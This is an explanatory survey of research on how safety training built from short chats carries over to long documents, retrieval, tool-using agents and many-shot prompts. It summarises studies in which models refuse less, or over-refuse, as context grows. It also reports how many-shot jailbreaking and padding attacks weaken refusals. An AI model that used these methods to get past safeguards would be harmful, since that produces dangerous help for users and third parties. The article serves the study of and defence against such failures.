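# Safety training on short chats and the contexts language models meet in use

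## How safety behaviour is trained and what a deployed model reads

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token. It gets most of its knowledge and skill from pretraining, in which it learns to predict a very large body of existing text. Pretraining alone does not reliably make a model decline to help with a crime or admit that it does not know something, so developers then use safety fine-tuning to teach it to refuse harmful requests, be honest and act within limits.

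The examples for that stage are mostly short conversations in which one person asks one question. In use, the same model may read a long contract, a conversation that has gone on for days, or the output of hundreds of commands it has run on someone's computer. The model's context is everything it reads before it produces its next output. The context format is the form of that material (its length, turns, roles, documents, examples and tool definitions), as distinct from the request.

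In 2025, *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* tested whether habits learned in one format hold in another. It used 100 harmful tasks for agents, which are models that act through software tools, in this case a web browser. The underlying model refused harmful instructions as a chatbot, but the browser agent running on it did not. The models in that study are now old, but the question is still open.

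### From messages to one sequence of tokens

A chat application displays separate messages, but the model receives them as a single sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library for open models, explains the conversion. A developer supplies a list of messages, each with a role and content. Messages with the "user" role contain what the person writes, and those with the "assistant" role contain what the model writes. The "system" role is for the system prompt, the instructions that the deployer places before the conversation.

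A chat template then joins the messages in order and inserts control tokens at the boundaries, such as markers that open and close the user's turn. For many models, the template ends with a marker that opens a new assistant turn, and the model continues from there. Because the model only continues the sequence, it may carry on writing the user's message if that last marker is missing.

Roles are a convention that the model learns from training data in the same template. Hugging Face describes two chat models that were both fine-tuned from Mistral-7B but use quite different role markers. Either model would perform drastically worse if given the wrong markers, even if every word of the conversation stayed the same.

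Tool use appears in the same sequence. A tool definition describes a function that the model may call, with its name and arguments; a tool call is structured output that makes outside software carry out an action. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented family of models, describes one arrangement, in which the definitions go into the system prompt, the calls sit between special tags inside the assistant's turn, and the results come back under a separate "environment" role. With tools, an assistant turn can therefore contain prose for a person to read or code for a machine to execute.

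### What a safety example contains

A typical safety training example pairs a harmful question with a refusal. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, divide such answers into a refusal statement, often a stock apology, and a rationale. In one of their examples, the request is for ways to make counterfeit money, and the rationale explains that counterfeiting is illegal and carries severe penalties. Most answers in the public dataset they used have both parts. Good safety data also includes harmless questions that contain alarming words, with full answers, so that the model does not learn to decline harmless requests (over-refusal).

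*Olmo 3* reports that about 110,000 of the 2.15 million prompts for supervised fine-tuning of its Instruct model, or 5%, come from three safety datasets. Another 227,579 prompts in the mixture are listed separately as tool-use data. This data contains refusals, but the ones the paper describes occur when information is missing or no suitable tool is available. In the later preference stage, about 10% of the prompts are safety prompts, and the tool-use set is not included.

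These safety prompts are very short. Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues (2026) measured Olmo 3's preference data, which they reused in *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models*. The safety prompts average 54 tokens and the preferred answers 612. Even the category labelled "long-context prompts" averages only 774 tokens. Olmo 3 is one project, and the leading companies do not publish their mixtures in this detail. Anthropic has, however, described the alignment data for its Claude 4 models as mostly chat.

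Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce such answers. For a context $x$ and an example answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Each training step makes the next token of the example answer more probable, given the context and the earlier part of the answer.

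Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works from comparisons. People, or models standing in for them, pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. A reward model learns to predict those choices and gives any answer a score $r(x,y)$. The language model then writes answers of its own and training shifts it towards the ones that score well:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

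The second term penalizes the model for drifting from its state before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the weight of that penalty. Many open projects use direct preference optimization (DPO), a related method that needs less compute because it learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) shows how to build such a set for safety training. The model answers each harmful prompt three times. If the answers include both a natural refusal and an unsafe reply, the refusal becomes the preferred answer and the unsafe reply the rejected one.

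Both formulas apply only to the contexts $x$ in the training set. If every $x$ that contains a harmful request is a question of about fifty tokens, training determines the model's behaviour for questions like that. How the model handles the same request at the end of a long agent run depends on how it generalizes.

### What a deployed model reads

The contexts of deployed models have grown quickly. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, analysed usage records from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of models. The average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000 by late 2025, and programming requests routinely exceeded 20,000. The study comes from OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z. It covers one platform popular with developers, so the averages may not hold for consumer chat. Still, 6,000 tokens is over a hundred times as long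 as the average safety prompt in Olmo 3's preference data.

An agent's context can be much longer. Anthropic's *Introducing Advanced Tool Use on the Claude Developer Platform* puts the tool definitions for five common services, including GitHub and Slack, at roughly 55,000 tokens before any conversation begins. Tool results then add to the context as the agent works. Anthropic's *Manage tool context* mentions long runs with hundreds of intermediate results.

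The table compares a one-turn safety example with a heavily equipped agent. The figures for the request and the tool definitions are the ones given above. The rest are round numbers for illustration.

| Part of the context | One-turn safety example (tokens) | Agent at work (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | none | 1,500 |
| Tool definitions | none | 55,000 |
| Worked examples | none | 2,000 |
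| Retrieved documents | none | 6,000 |
| Earlier turns | none | 4,000 |
| Tool results | none | 15,000 |
| The request itself | 54 | 54 |
| Total before the reply | 54 | about 83,500 |
| What the model writes next | a refusal with reasons | prose or a tool call |

The request makes up about one token in 1,500 in the right-hand column. Many agents work with less context than this, partly because developers can now leave out tool definitions until the model searches for them and delete old results as the agent runs.

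The columns differ in five ways. The agent's context is longer. It contains documents, whose text may come from neither the user nor the developer. It contains examples, and a model can pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without a change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. It has more turns, so the model reads its own earlier output as well as the user's messages. It also includes tools, which let the model take actions as well as write text. Real agent runs usually change all five at once, so when behaviour gets worse, it is hard to tell which of them caused it.

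### Refusal and honesty as trained behaviours

A refusal is an output in which a model declines a request. The refusal rate is the share of requests a model declines, and it means little without the set of requests and the format used. A model may also say "I can't tell you that" because it doesn't know the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) separates this case from safety refusals with pairs of nearly identical prompts, one unanswerable and the other unsafe.

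Refusal might depend on format because models are trained to refuse at the start of a prose reply to a short question. An agent may need to stop halfway through a job, after twenty successful tool calls, when the most likely continuation is another call.

Refusal is sometimes the wrong response. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, discusses a request to find and dispatch a fire crew to a burning building, where declining could be among the least safe things an agent does. In another case, a user asks for as much disk space as possible to be freed, and the safe agent infers that it should keep important files. A refusal rate doesn't show whether the agent acted safely in either case.

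Honesty, for a language model, means asserting what it has grounds to believe, admitting when it lacks grounds, and reporting its own actions accurately. Some preference data covers part of this. UltraFeedback, one of the sets in Olmo 3's preference mixture, uses a judge model to score answers on criteria that include truthfulness and honesty. Lecorvé and colleagues found that its prompts average 209 tokens. In a short exchange, the model's claims are usually about facts in the world. When the context includes a long report, they are often about what the report contains, and at the end of an agent run they may be about whether the agent ran the tests it was supposed to run. A model could be careful about facts in the world but have had very little training on claims about a document or its own actions.

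### Three explanations for a gap

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two failure modes to explain why adversarial prompts still worked on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. "Competing objectives" arise when a model's capabilities and its safety goals conflict. "Mismatched generalization" occurs when safety training fails to carry over to a domain in which the model is capable. This can happen because pretraining covers almost every kind of text, while safety training covers a much smaller range.

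That work dealt with attacks on models that developers replaced long ago, so it is not evidence about current ones. The definition is still in use, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) repeats it almost unchanged. But it only describes a gap and does not explain the cause, for which there are at least three possible explanations.

The simplest problem is that the safety data never included the format the model meets in use. Without guidance, the model may fall back on its pretraining prior, the behaviour it would show from pretraining alone, and a plausible continuation of a log full of tool calls is another tool call. Such gaps may hurt safety more than skill. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) trained models to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher, in a simulated drone and in a language-model agent for customer records.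 Both teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks (errors of 1.38 and 1.00 for the language model, with overlapping margins), but the safe teacher's behaviour was considerably harder to carry over to new tasks.

A second possibility is that the format acts as a cue. The training data does include the format, but nearly always with one behaviour, so the model learns to associate the two. *How I Aligned Your Model* added harmless short requests to its dataset because its safety data would otherwise have paired short task requests almost exclusively with refusals.

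Kim and Kim tested how the wording of refusals in training affects a model's behaviour. After training on refusals that opened with the stock statement, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of a set of harmless questions that merely sound dangerous. When the refusals contained only the rationale, it answered 71%. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. A cue could equally make a model more permissive. If tool definitions appear in training only alongside cooperative tool use, the model may learn to treat them as a signal to cooperate. Olmo 3's training mixture roughly fits this pattern, though counting prompts cannot show that the model learned any such rule.

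The third explanation is lower competence. A model may miss the harmful sentence on page forty because it reads long documents badly. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes trained agents that do nothing sensible in a new setting from those that stay capable but pursue the wrong goal. Incompetence can also make a model look safer, since an agent that bungles every tool call will complete few harmful tasks. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives examples of fine-tuned models whose answers are so incoherent that they can't be reliably judged "safe" or "unsafe".

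The remedy depends on the cause. If the safety data doesn't cover the new format, developers need to add safety data in that format. If the model has learned to treat the format as a misleading cue, they need data that pairs the format with both refusal and help, since more of the same lopsided data would make the problem worse. If the model isn't competent enough, they need a better model.

### Why requests have to match

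Suppose a model refuses 95% of the requests in a chat benchmark and 40% of those in an agent benchmark. The two benchmarks ask for different things, so the difference could come from the format or from the requests. Matched requests remove the second possibility: researchers write the same request in two or more formats and compare refusal item by item. For $n$ requests, with $R(q_i, f)$ as the refusal rate on request $q_i$ in format $f$, the effect of tools is

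$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[R(q_i,\text{chat}) - R(q_i,\text{tools})\big].$$

*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, by Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, describes the failure that such a comparison detects, in which safety does not generalize across inputs with the same meaning.

Changing the format in steps makes the comparison more informative. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) first presented harmful behaviours from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, as plain conversation. It then added an agent framing, showed the model the tools but told it to reply in prose, and finally had the model act. Refusal rates fell from the first condition to the last in all eight models, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points.

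Requests can never be matched perfectly across formats. Explaining how to send a threatening message and sending one are different acts, and a model might have reason to treat them differently. A good design therefore also includes a harmless version of each request, which keeps the wording and structure and removes only the harm. If a model handles the harmless versions well in the new format but refuses fewer of the harmful requests there, low competence probably isn't the explanation. To distinguish missing coverage from a misleading cue, researchers need to change the training data and test the model again.

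## Long inputs and documents

Adding a document to a request makes the context longer and gives the model text on some subject, usually the subject of the request. Length might weaken a refusal because the harmful request becomes a tiny part of the input. Relevant text might weaken it by making the request look like an ordinary reading task or by supplying the answer. Many studies change length and content together, so their results are easy to misread as effects of length.

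### How models come to read long inputs

Length generalization means keeping a learned behaviour on inputs longer than those seen in training. Language models depend on it because training on long sequences takes a lot of compute, so developers do most pretraining on fairly short sequences and later extend the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can take in.

The main difficulty is position. A model works out how strongly one token should draw on an earlier one by comparing a query vector $q$ for the first with a key vector $k$ for the second. In most open models, a method called rotary position embedding (RoPE) rotates both vectors by angles that grow with their positions in the text. At position $m$, it turns the $i$-th pair of numbers in a vector of length $d$ by the angle $m\,b^{-2i/d}$, where $b$ is a constant. The comparison then depends only on the distance between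 the two tokens:

$$(R_m q)^\top (R_n k) = q^\top R_{n-m}\,k.$$

A model pretrained on sequences of 8,000 tokens was not trained on the rotations for a distance of 50,000. Developers can raise $b$, which slows the rotations so that a large distance produces angles closer to those in pretraining. They then usually continue pretraining on long texts so that the weights adapt. *When Long Helps Short* (2025), for example, used a model derived from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a context window that continued pretraining had extended to 512,000 tokens.

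This stage makes the model better at reading a long report but does not teach it how to respond to a harmful request that comes with one.

### Short instruction examples and ordinary long tasks

*Generalizing From Short to Long* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether short training examples are enough for ordinary work on long texts, rather than for safety. The researchers trained four versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with a window of 64,000 tokens. One was trained only on general chat data. The other three were also trained on 800 examples of a search task, in which the model has to find random identifiers in a text. For one of these three, the text contained only the sentences with the identifiers. For the other two, unrelated essay text surrounded those sentences, about 1,000 tokens in one case and about 64,000 in the other.

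As the test inputs grew longer, the version trained only on chat did worse than the untuned model on three of the four search tasks. The version trained without distracting text did worse when the test included some, but with just 1,000 tokens of it in training, accuracy stayed above 90% on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. The 64,000-token examples gave almost perfect results.

So short examples can work if they have the structure of the long task. This is a bad sign for standard safety data, since a bare question contains nothing the model has to ignore. However, the test was artificial, and the training and test texts came from the same set of essays, which probably raised the trained versions' scores.

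Other papers disagree about whether fine-tuning on short examples can preserve performance on long inputs. *When Long Helps Short* cites an earlier finding by Gao and colleagues that it can. *Bootstrap Your Own Context Length* (2024), which extended a model's window to a million tokens, found that it could not. After fine-tuning on instruction data of at most 4,000 tokens, the model's score fell from 83.0 to 46.6 as the tests got longer. Adjusting the RoPE constant without any training worked better at long lengths. The papers may disagree because their starting models differed, since a model already pretrained on a lot of long text has less left to learn from its instruction data.

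Training on long examples seems to do little harm to performance on short tasks. *When Long Helps Short* found that it generally improved performance. *LongForge* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on two new long-context mixtures, and the model's average scores on nine short benchmarks were 62.42 and 64.46, higher than with any of the seven long datasets used for comparison. On Qwen3.5-4B, the new mixtures came within 0.8 points of the best alternative. These comparisons are only between long datasets, so they don't show whether all of the datasets lowered the original model's scores.

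### Harmful requests with a document attached

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 1,543 cases, each pairing an instruction with a document. The documents average 5,424 words. Annotators used keywords such as bribery or self-harm to search the web for texts. For each text, they wrote three instructions that might draw out a harmful answer, and the researchers kept the most provocative one. One case pairs a study of the finances of the Dutch cocaine trade with a request for ways to take part in that trade.

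All 16 models gave fewer safe answers when the instruction came with the document than when it came alone. The safe share fell from 74.2% to 13.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 94.0% to 76.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Safety on the instructions alone did not predict safety on the long inputs. Llama-3.1-8B ranked second of the eight open models without the document and seventh with it.

The two figures in each pair use different criteria, however. Lu and colleagues ran each long case twice, with the instruction before the document and then after it, and counted the case as safe only if both answers were safe. They ran the short version only once. A model could therefore score lower on the long version even if the document had no effect on it. If Llama-3.1-8B's two answers were independent and each had a 74.2% chance of being safe, both would be safe only 55% of the time.

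It is possible to work out how much of the fall this could explain. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the safe shares for the two placements and $s_{12}$ the share of cases with two safe answers. The share with at least one safe answer is $s_1+s_2-s_{12}$, which cannot exceed 1, so

$$\frac{s_1+s_2}{2} \le \frac{1+s_{12}}{2}.$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, the average over the two placements is therefore at most 56.7%, or 17.5 percentage points below its score without the document. The true average fall is between 17.5 and 60.8 points. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it is between 5.6 and 17.2 points. The document made both models less safe, but the published differences are the largest the data allow. For six of the 16 models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1-70B, the stricter rule could account for the whole decline.

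The requests don't match perfectly either. One instruction is to rewrite the article to claim that all wars are just. Without the article, the model has nothing to rewrite, and asking for the missing text would be a harmless answer. Rewriting and summarizing make up 361 of the 1,543 cases, so this may have made the scores on short inputs look somewhat better than they should.

Still, the type of task clearly matters. With the document present, models answered questions safely 46.3% of the time on average, but the average was below 30% for writing, brainstorming, summarizing and rewriting. Safety benchmarks consist largely of questions, and safety training data may well have the same bias.

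Lu and colleagues also added safety instructions to the prompt. A simple reminder raised Llama-3.1-8B's safe share on the long cases from 13.4% to 60.2%, and a stronger prompt about prioritizing safety raised it to 84.4%. With the same two prompts, GPT-4o's safe share rose from 40.4% to 87.4% and 95.2%. The models could evidently recognize most of the requests as harmful even with thousands of words of other text in the context, but didn't act on this by default. This counts against lower competence as the main explanation. Prompts like these may also make a model decline harmless work on documents.

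### What length does on its own

To separate the effects of length and subject matter, Lu and colleagues gave 400 of their instructions to four models, either with no added text or with one of three texts of equal length: random words, a document on a different safety topic, or the original document. All four models were least safe with the original document, while random words and the unrelated document gave similar results. Relevance made a clear difference for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Results for the two Llama 3.1 models differed only slightly among the three kinds of text, so most of their loss of safety came from having any long text in the context.

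A second experiment varied the amount of relevant text. The researchers cut long documents into 100-word paragraphs and added them in order of relevance, starting with the most relevant. Safety in the Llama models kept declining as the text grew. In the GPT-4o models, it dropped sharply with the first 500 words and then barely changed.

Lu and colleagues tested models that developers have since replaced. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) report newer figures for 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They mainly study an attack, but one of their control conditions, which placed 100 openly harmful requests inside unrelated books, isolates the effect of length quite well. The average share of safe responses was 100% with no book text, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. GPT-5.2 and both Claude models stayed at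 100% at both lengths. Gemini 3 Flash fell to 72% and then 55%, which accounts for a large part of the average decline.

The scoring was lenient because it counted partial help as safe. A response was unsafe only if a judge model gave it the top score of five. Some responses may also have been scored as safe only because the model failed to find the request. When Fu and colleagues hid harmless requests in the same way, GPT-oss-20b recovered 95% of them with no added text but only 75% at 64,000 tokens. Its 99% safe score on harmful requests at that length therefore probably includes some requests it missed.

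Longer inputs reduced safety more when the text only implied the harmful aim. The average safe share in these cases was 55% even without any book text, and it fell to 43% at 16,000 tokens and 42% at 64,000. More reasoning before the answer helped. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-120b's safe share rose from 12% at its lowest reasoning setting to 63% at its highest. This pattern is consistent with a model that can apply its safety training but doesn't always detect when it should.

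Research on safety classifiers, models that label text as safe or unsafe to filter a chatbot's inputs and outputs, suggests one reason why length would matter. *LongGuard* (2026) reports that the share of unsafe texts classifiers caught fell by about 50 percentage points on average between inputs of 250 and 32,000 tokens. Lengthening the input by surrounding one unsafe passage with harmless text cut detection from 76.0% to 25.1%, while repeating the unsafe passage throughout cut it only from 85.4% to 67.5%. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution, the shrinking share of harmful text in the input, and less came from the number of tokens.

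A chatbot deciding whether to refuse is in a slightly different position from a classifier, because the user's request usually comes at one end of the context and the template marks it as the user's. Dilution should matter more when the harmful material is inside a document or a tool result.

#### Padding an agent's context

Agents' contexts can grow much longer than those in these chat tests. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to tasks from AgentHarm, the benchmark of harmful agent tasks that the *Tool Mediation* study also used. The models had tools in every condition, so only the padding changed. They chose the easiest version of each task, with detailed steps and a hint about which tool to call first, so that a failure would more likely come from the padding than from the task's difficulty.

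Longer padding raised refusal rates in some models and lowered them in others. With random tokens placed after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% as the padding grew, but the size of the drop is unclear because the paper's abstract gives about 10% at 200,000 tokens while the results section describes a fall by half. GPT-5 refused most tasks at every length tested. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often with up to 50,000 tokens of padding, then more often near the limit of its context window.

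A lower refusal rate did not always lead to more harm, because padding also made some agents less competent. Grok 4 Fast's performance collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, although its advertised context window is 2 million, and by 200,000 tokens it scored zero on harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from about 80% to 40%. DeepSeek-V3.1 is more worrying because its score on harmful tasks rose slightly as its refusals fell, while its score on harmless tasks dropped only 10 percentage points across the whole range.

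The kind of padding and its position mattered too. GPT-4.1-nano did best with unrelated fiction, less well with relevant encyclopedia text, worse with random tokens and worst with descriptions of other tasks. Both models tested for position got worse faster when the padding came after the task. The model then has to follow an instruction from far back in its context, which agents can also fail to do in long runs. Some refusals came only after the agent had called a tool, when part of the harm may already have happened. For Grok 4 Fast, the proportion of these late refusals grew with context length.

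Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that the models may have lost capability on long tasks because they were trained mostly on short sequences, but they had no access to the training data to check this. They attribute the shifts in refusal more generally to differences in safety training between the models, though they suspect that something else triggered some of the extra refusals. Filters run by the companies that host the models could also have contributed. The experiment shows that refusal is unstable at these lengths, but not whether this is because safety training didn't cover long inputs or because the models are less competent on them.

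### What relevant text does

Much of the evidence on relevant text comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection for passages related to a question and puts them in the model's context. Developers use RAG mainly to make answers more accurate, though a retrieved passage can also lead a model to a false answer. If the collection is harmless, answers with RAG might seem likely to be at least as safe as answers without it.

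An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without the five best-matching paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight of the models gave unsafe answers markedly more often with the paragraphs. The share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2% for Llama-3-8B and stayed very low for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained a harmful passage, and Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time when all five paragraphs were safe. These cases made up 81.8% of its unsafe answers, so harmful passages were not the main cause. Even a single paragraph could change a model's behaviour, and more paragraphs tended to make it worse.

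An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found that the model sometimes put harmless information to harmful use, for instance by turning a passage on how police track vehicles with GPS into advice on evading pursuit. In other answers, it added harmful details from its own knowledge, even though the prompt told it to use only the documents. They suspect that a request to summarize sources doesn't resemble the requests in safety training, so the model treats it as a reading task and tries to be as helpful as possible. This is the coverage explanation, but they did not test it by changing the training data. Their two conditions also used different instructions, so some of the effect may come from the instruction to answer from documents.

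Gemma-7B looked safe with retrieval, apparently because it was bad at using the passages. It also declined 22.2% of harmless questions and answered only 42.5% correctly, far below the other models.

#### Separating the topic from the answer

For *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) wrote harmful questions from Wikipedia articles and asked five open models 346 of them in four conditions: without documents, with random harmless documents, with documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with a set of documents that contained the answer. The table gives the percentage of harmful questions that each model answered correctly.

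| Model | No documents | Random documents | Same topic, no answer | Answer included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 2.0 | 8.7 | 74.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 0.3 | 4.3 | 41.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 0.9 | 18.8 | 90.7 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 3.2 | 12.7 | 41.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 2.3 | 17.3 | 82.9 |

Because a correct answer isn't always harmful, three safety classifiers also judged each response. The overall pattern was similar. Every model was most harmful when the documents contained the answer and safest with random documents. With documents on the same topic, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were no more harmful than without documents, while Phi was slightly more harmful and Qwen clearly more so. In one case, Qwen gave a harmful procedure even after noting that the documents lacked the information.

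Random documents changed the reason for the refusals. Without documents, Phi-4 declined a question about causing fatal car accidents, saying the act was harmful. With random documents about gardening, it said the texts didn't mention the subject. A refusal based on missing information disappears once the search finds a document that covers the subject, so random documents are not a reliable safeguard.

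This may also explain why irrelevant text made Llama-3.1-8B less safe in the tests by Lu and colleagues but safer here. The answer to a factual question can be missing from the documents, and the model can respond that it is. An instruction to write or brainstorm something doesn't require an answer from the documents. The choice of questions may also help explain the same-topic result. The models could answer only 6% to 26% of the questions without documents, so they often had little harmful knowledge that a related text could elicit.

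Capability doesn't explain the results. All five models answered at least 82% of harmless questions correctly when the documents contained the answer, and the models that did better on these questions tended to answer fewer harmful ones. That tendency is weak evidence because it comes from five small models and a single run. The classifiers also agreed only moderately about which answers were harmful.

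#### Pages that warn against the act

A retrieved page that argues against a harmful act could still weaken a model's refusal if the page's relevance to the request is the problem. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, collected 1,405 real web pages related to 320 harmful requests and rated how strongly each page opposed or supported the act. Across eight models, even pages with warnings and counterarguments raised harmful compliance by an average of 25% compared with no retrieval. The researchers attribute the harmful content in the answers to the model rather than the pages.

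The models in that comparison fetched the page with a tool, so the figure includes any effect of the tool itself. In another condition of the same study, the researchers pasted the page text directly into the prompt. On a scale from 1 to 5, harmfulness averaged 2.66 with the tool and 2.47 with pasted text, so most of the harmfulness was present without the tool.

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* that the loss of safety is largely independent of what a model retrieves, which seems to contradict the findings above. In one of their two tests of harmful requests, GPT-4o mini refused 96% on its own, 85% as an agent that could search Wikipedia and 85% to 89% as an agent that could search the web. The experiments varied the source, depth and accuracy of retrieval, but every version searched for material related to the request, and none used random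 documents. The results therefore show that better or deeper searching makes little difference, but they do not test whether the relevance of the documents matters. The agents also gained tools and documents together, so the documents alone may not explain the drop in refusals.

Documents can also cause the opposite error. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes models that decline harmless questions because some of the retrieved passages are harmful. These models respond to the nature of the documents when they should respond to what the user wants. Safety training on bare questions never requires a model to distinguish the two, because the prompts contain no documents.

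### Training on long safety examples

The obvious remedy is to include long inputs in the safety data. In *LongSafety*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a training set of 17,000 examples averaging 40,900 tokens. The study is separate from Lu and colleagues' benchmark of the same name. Every example ends in a safe response. In most of them, a harmful question follows a harmless context. In the others, the context includes some harmful passages or is harmful throughout, as in a long series of harmful dialogues.

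Better results after such training could come from the length of the examples or just from their questions and answers. To separate these effects, Huang and colleagues made a short version of the dataset that kept the questions and answers but removed the long context. They mixed each version in equal parts with LongAlign, a set of general long-context instruction data, so that both groups of models were trained on long inputs. They did the same with two common sets of short safety data, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails. The table shows the percentage of safe choices on their own test, with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens.

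| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.19 | 51.44 |
| HH-RLHF + LongAlign | 44.70 | 52.26 |
| BeaverTails + LongAlign | 46.40 | 50.80 |
| Short version + LongAlign | 50.40 | 59.06 |
| Full version + LongAlign | 54.50 | 63.68 |

The full version raised Llama's score by 11.3 percentage points and Qwen's by 12.2, while the short version raised them by 7.2 and 7.6. Without any long safety examples, the short version produced slightly less than two-thirds of the full version's gain, and the long context added the rest. Ordinary short safety data raised scores little, even alongside long general data. The content of the examples mattered more than their length, probably in part because half of the test's ten tasks also appear in the training set.

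The remaining gap of four to five points gives some support to the coverage explanation. The test has about 1,000 questions, so each score has a sampling error of roughly 1.6 points. A gap of this size in both models is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain. The short version may also be worse data, because some of its questions refer to a text that has been removed, and the model learns answers that make little sense without it. A result on SALAD-Bench, a test of short adversarial prompts, suggests this. The full version raised Llama's score from 5.9 to 33.7, while the short version raised it only to 13.8. If length coverage were the only difference, there would be little reason for the long examples to do so much better on short prompts. A cleaner control would keep a short, relevant extract from each document.

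The training carried over to longer inputs, but unevenly. Huang and colleagues trained on inputs of at most 32,000 tokens. They also tested the models trained on the safety set without LongAlign at 128,000 tokens. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 49.6% to 64.6% at that length, but Llama-3.1-8B only from 49.3% to 50.7%. On the five kinds of task missing from the training set, Qwen rose from 46.4% to 69.4% and Llama from 44.9% to 56.9%. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B also improved on the unseen tasks, but fell from 53.9% to 49.6% on the tasks it had trained on. Its score on texts with some harmful passages fell by nine points.

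General ability did not decline, and scores rose slightly on most standard benchmarks for both short and long inputs. Most of the safety improvement came within the first 400 training steps, or about 3,200 examples, so a developer might not need a very large training set.

All of the long-context safety scores come from multiple-choice questions. Each question offers four responses: one that misunderstands the task, one that misses the relevant information, one that notices the danger but answers unsafely, and one that is safe. This format usefully separates noticing harm from acting on it. The original Llama-3.1-8B chose a response that noticed the danger 63.0% of the time but chose the safe one only 43.2% of the time, so on about a fifth of the questions it recognized the problem and still preferred an unsafe answer. But the test records only which letter the model finds most probable,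 whereas in use the model has to write a safe answer itself after 40,000 tokens of other text. Huang and colleagues list the lack of open-ended testing as a limitation of their study.

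## Many examples in the prompt

Developers put worked examples in a prompt to show a model what they want, and more examples usually improve the results. This in-context learning works for harmful behaviour too. If the prompt shows an assistant answering one harmful question after another, the model becomes more likely to answer the next one.

### How examples compete with safety training

When one speaker in a transcript has answered fifty questions in a row, pretraining makes a fifty-first answer the likely next line. If the next question is harmful, safety training makes a refusal more likely, but the earlier answers still push the model towards answering.

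The role markers probably strengthen the pattern. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, point out that training text in the assistant's role usually shows a model following its instructions and limits, while text in the user's role may contain anything. A model may therefore treat earlier assistant turns as a guide to how the assistant behaves, even if it did not write them.

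### A power law in the number of examples

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, measured how this effect grows. The table shows the percentage of harmful questions that Claude 2.0, a model from 2023, answered harmfully after different numbers of examples.

| Examples | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
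| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

A test that stopped at eight examples would have found almost nothing wrong. For this reason, the researchers also measured the probability that the model assigned to particular harmful replies, which can change long before the model starts to write such replies. They used the negative log-likelihood, which is zero if the model is certain to give a reply and grows as the reply becomes less probable. In its simplest form, their result is

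$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful reply}\mid n\text{ examples})\big] = C\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

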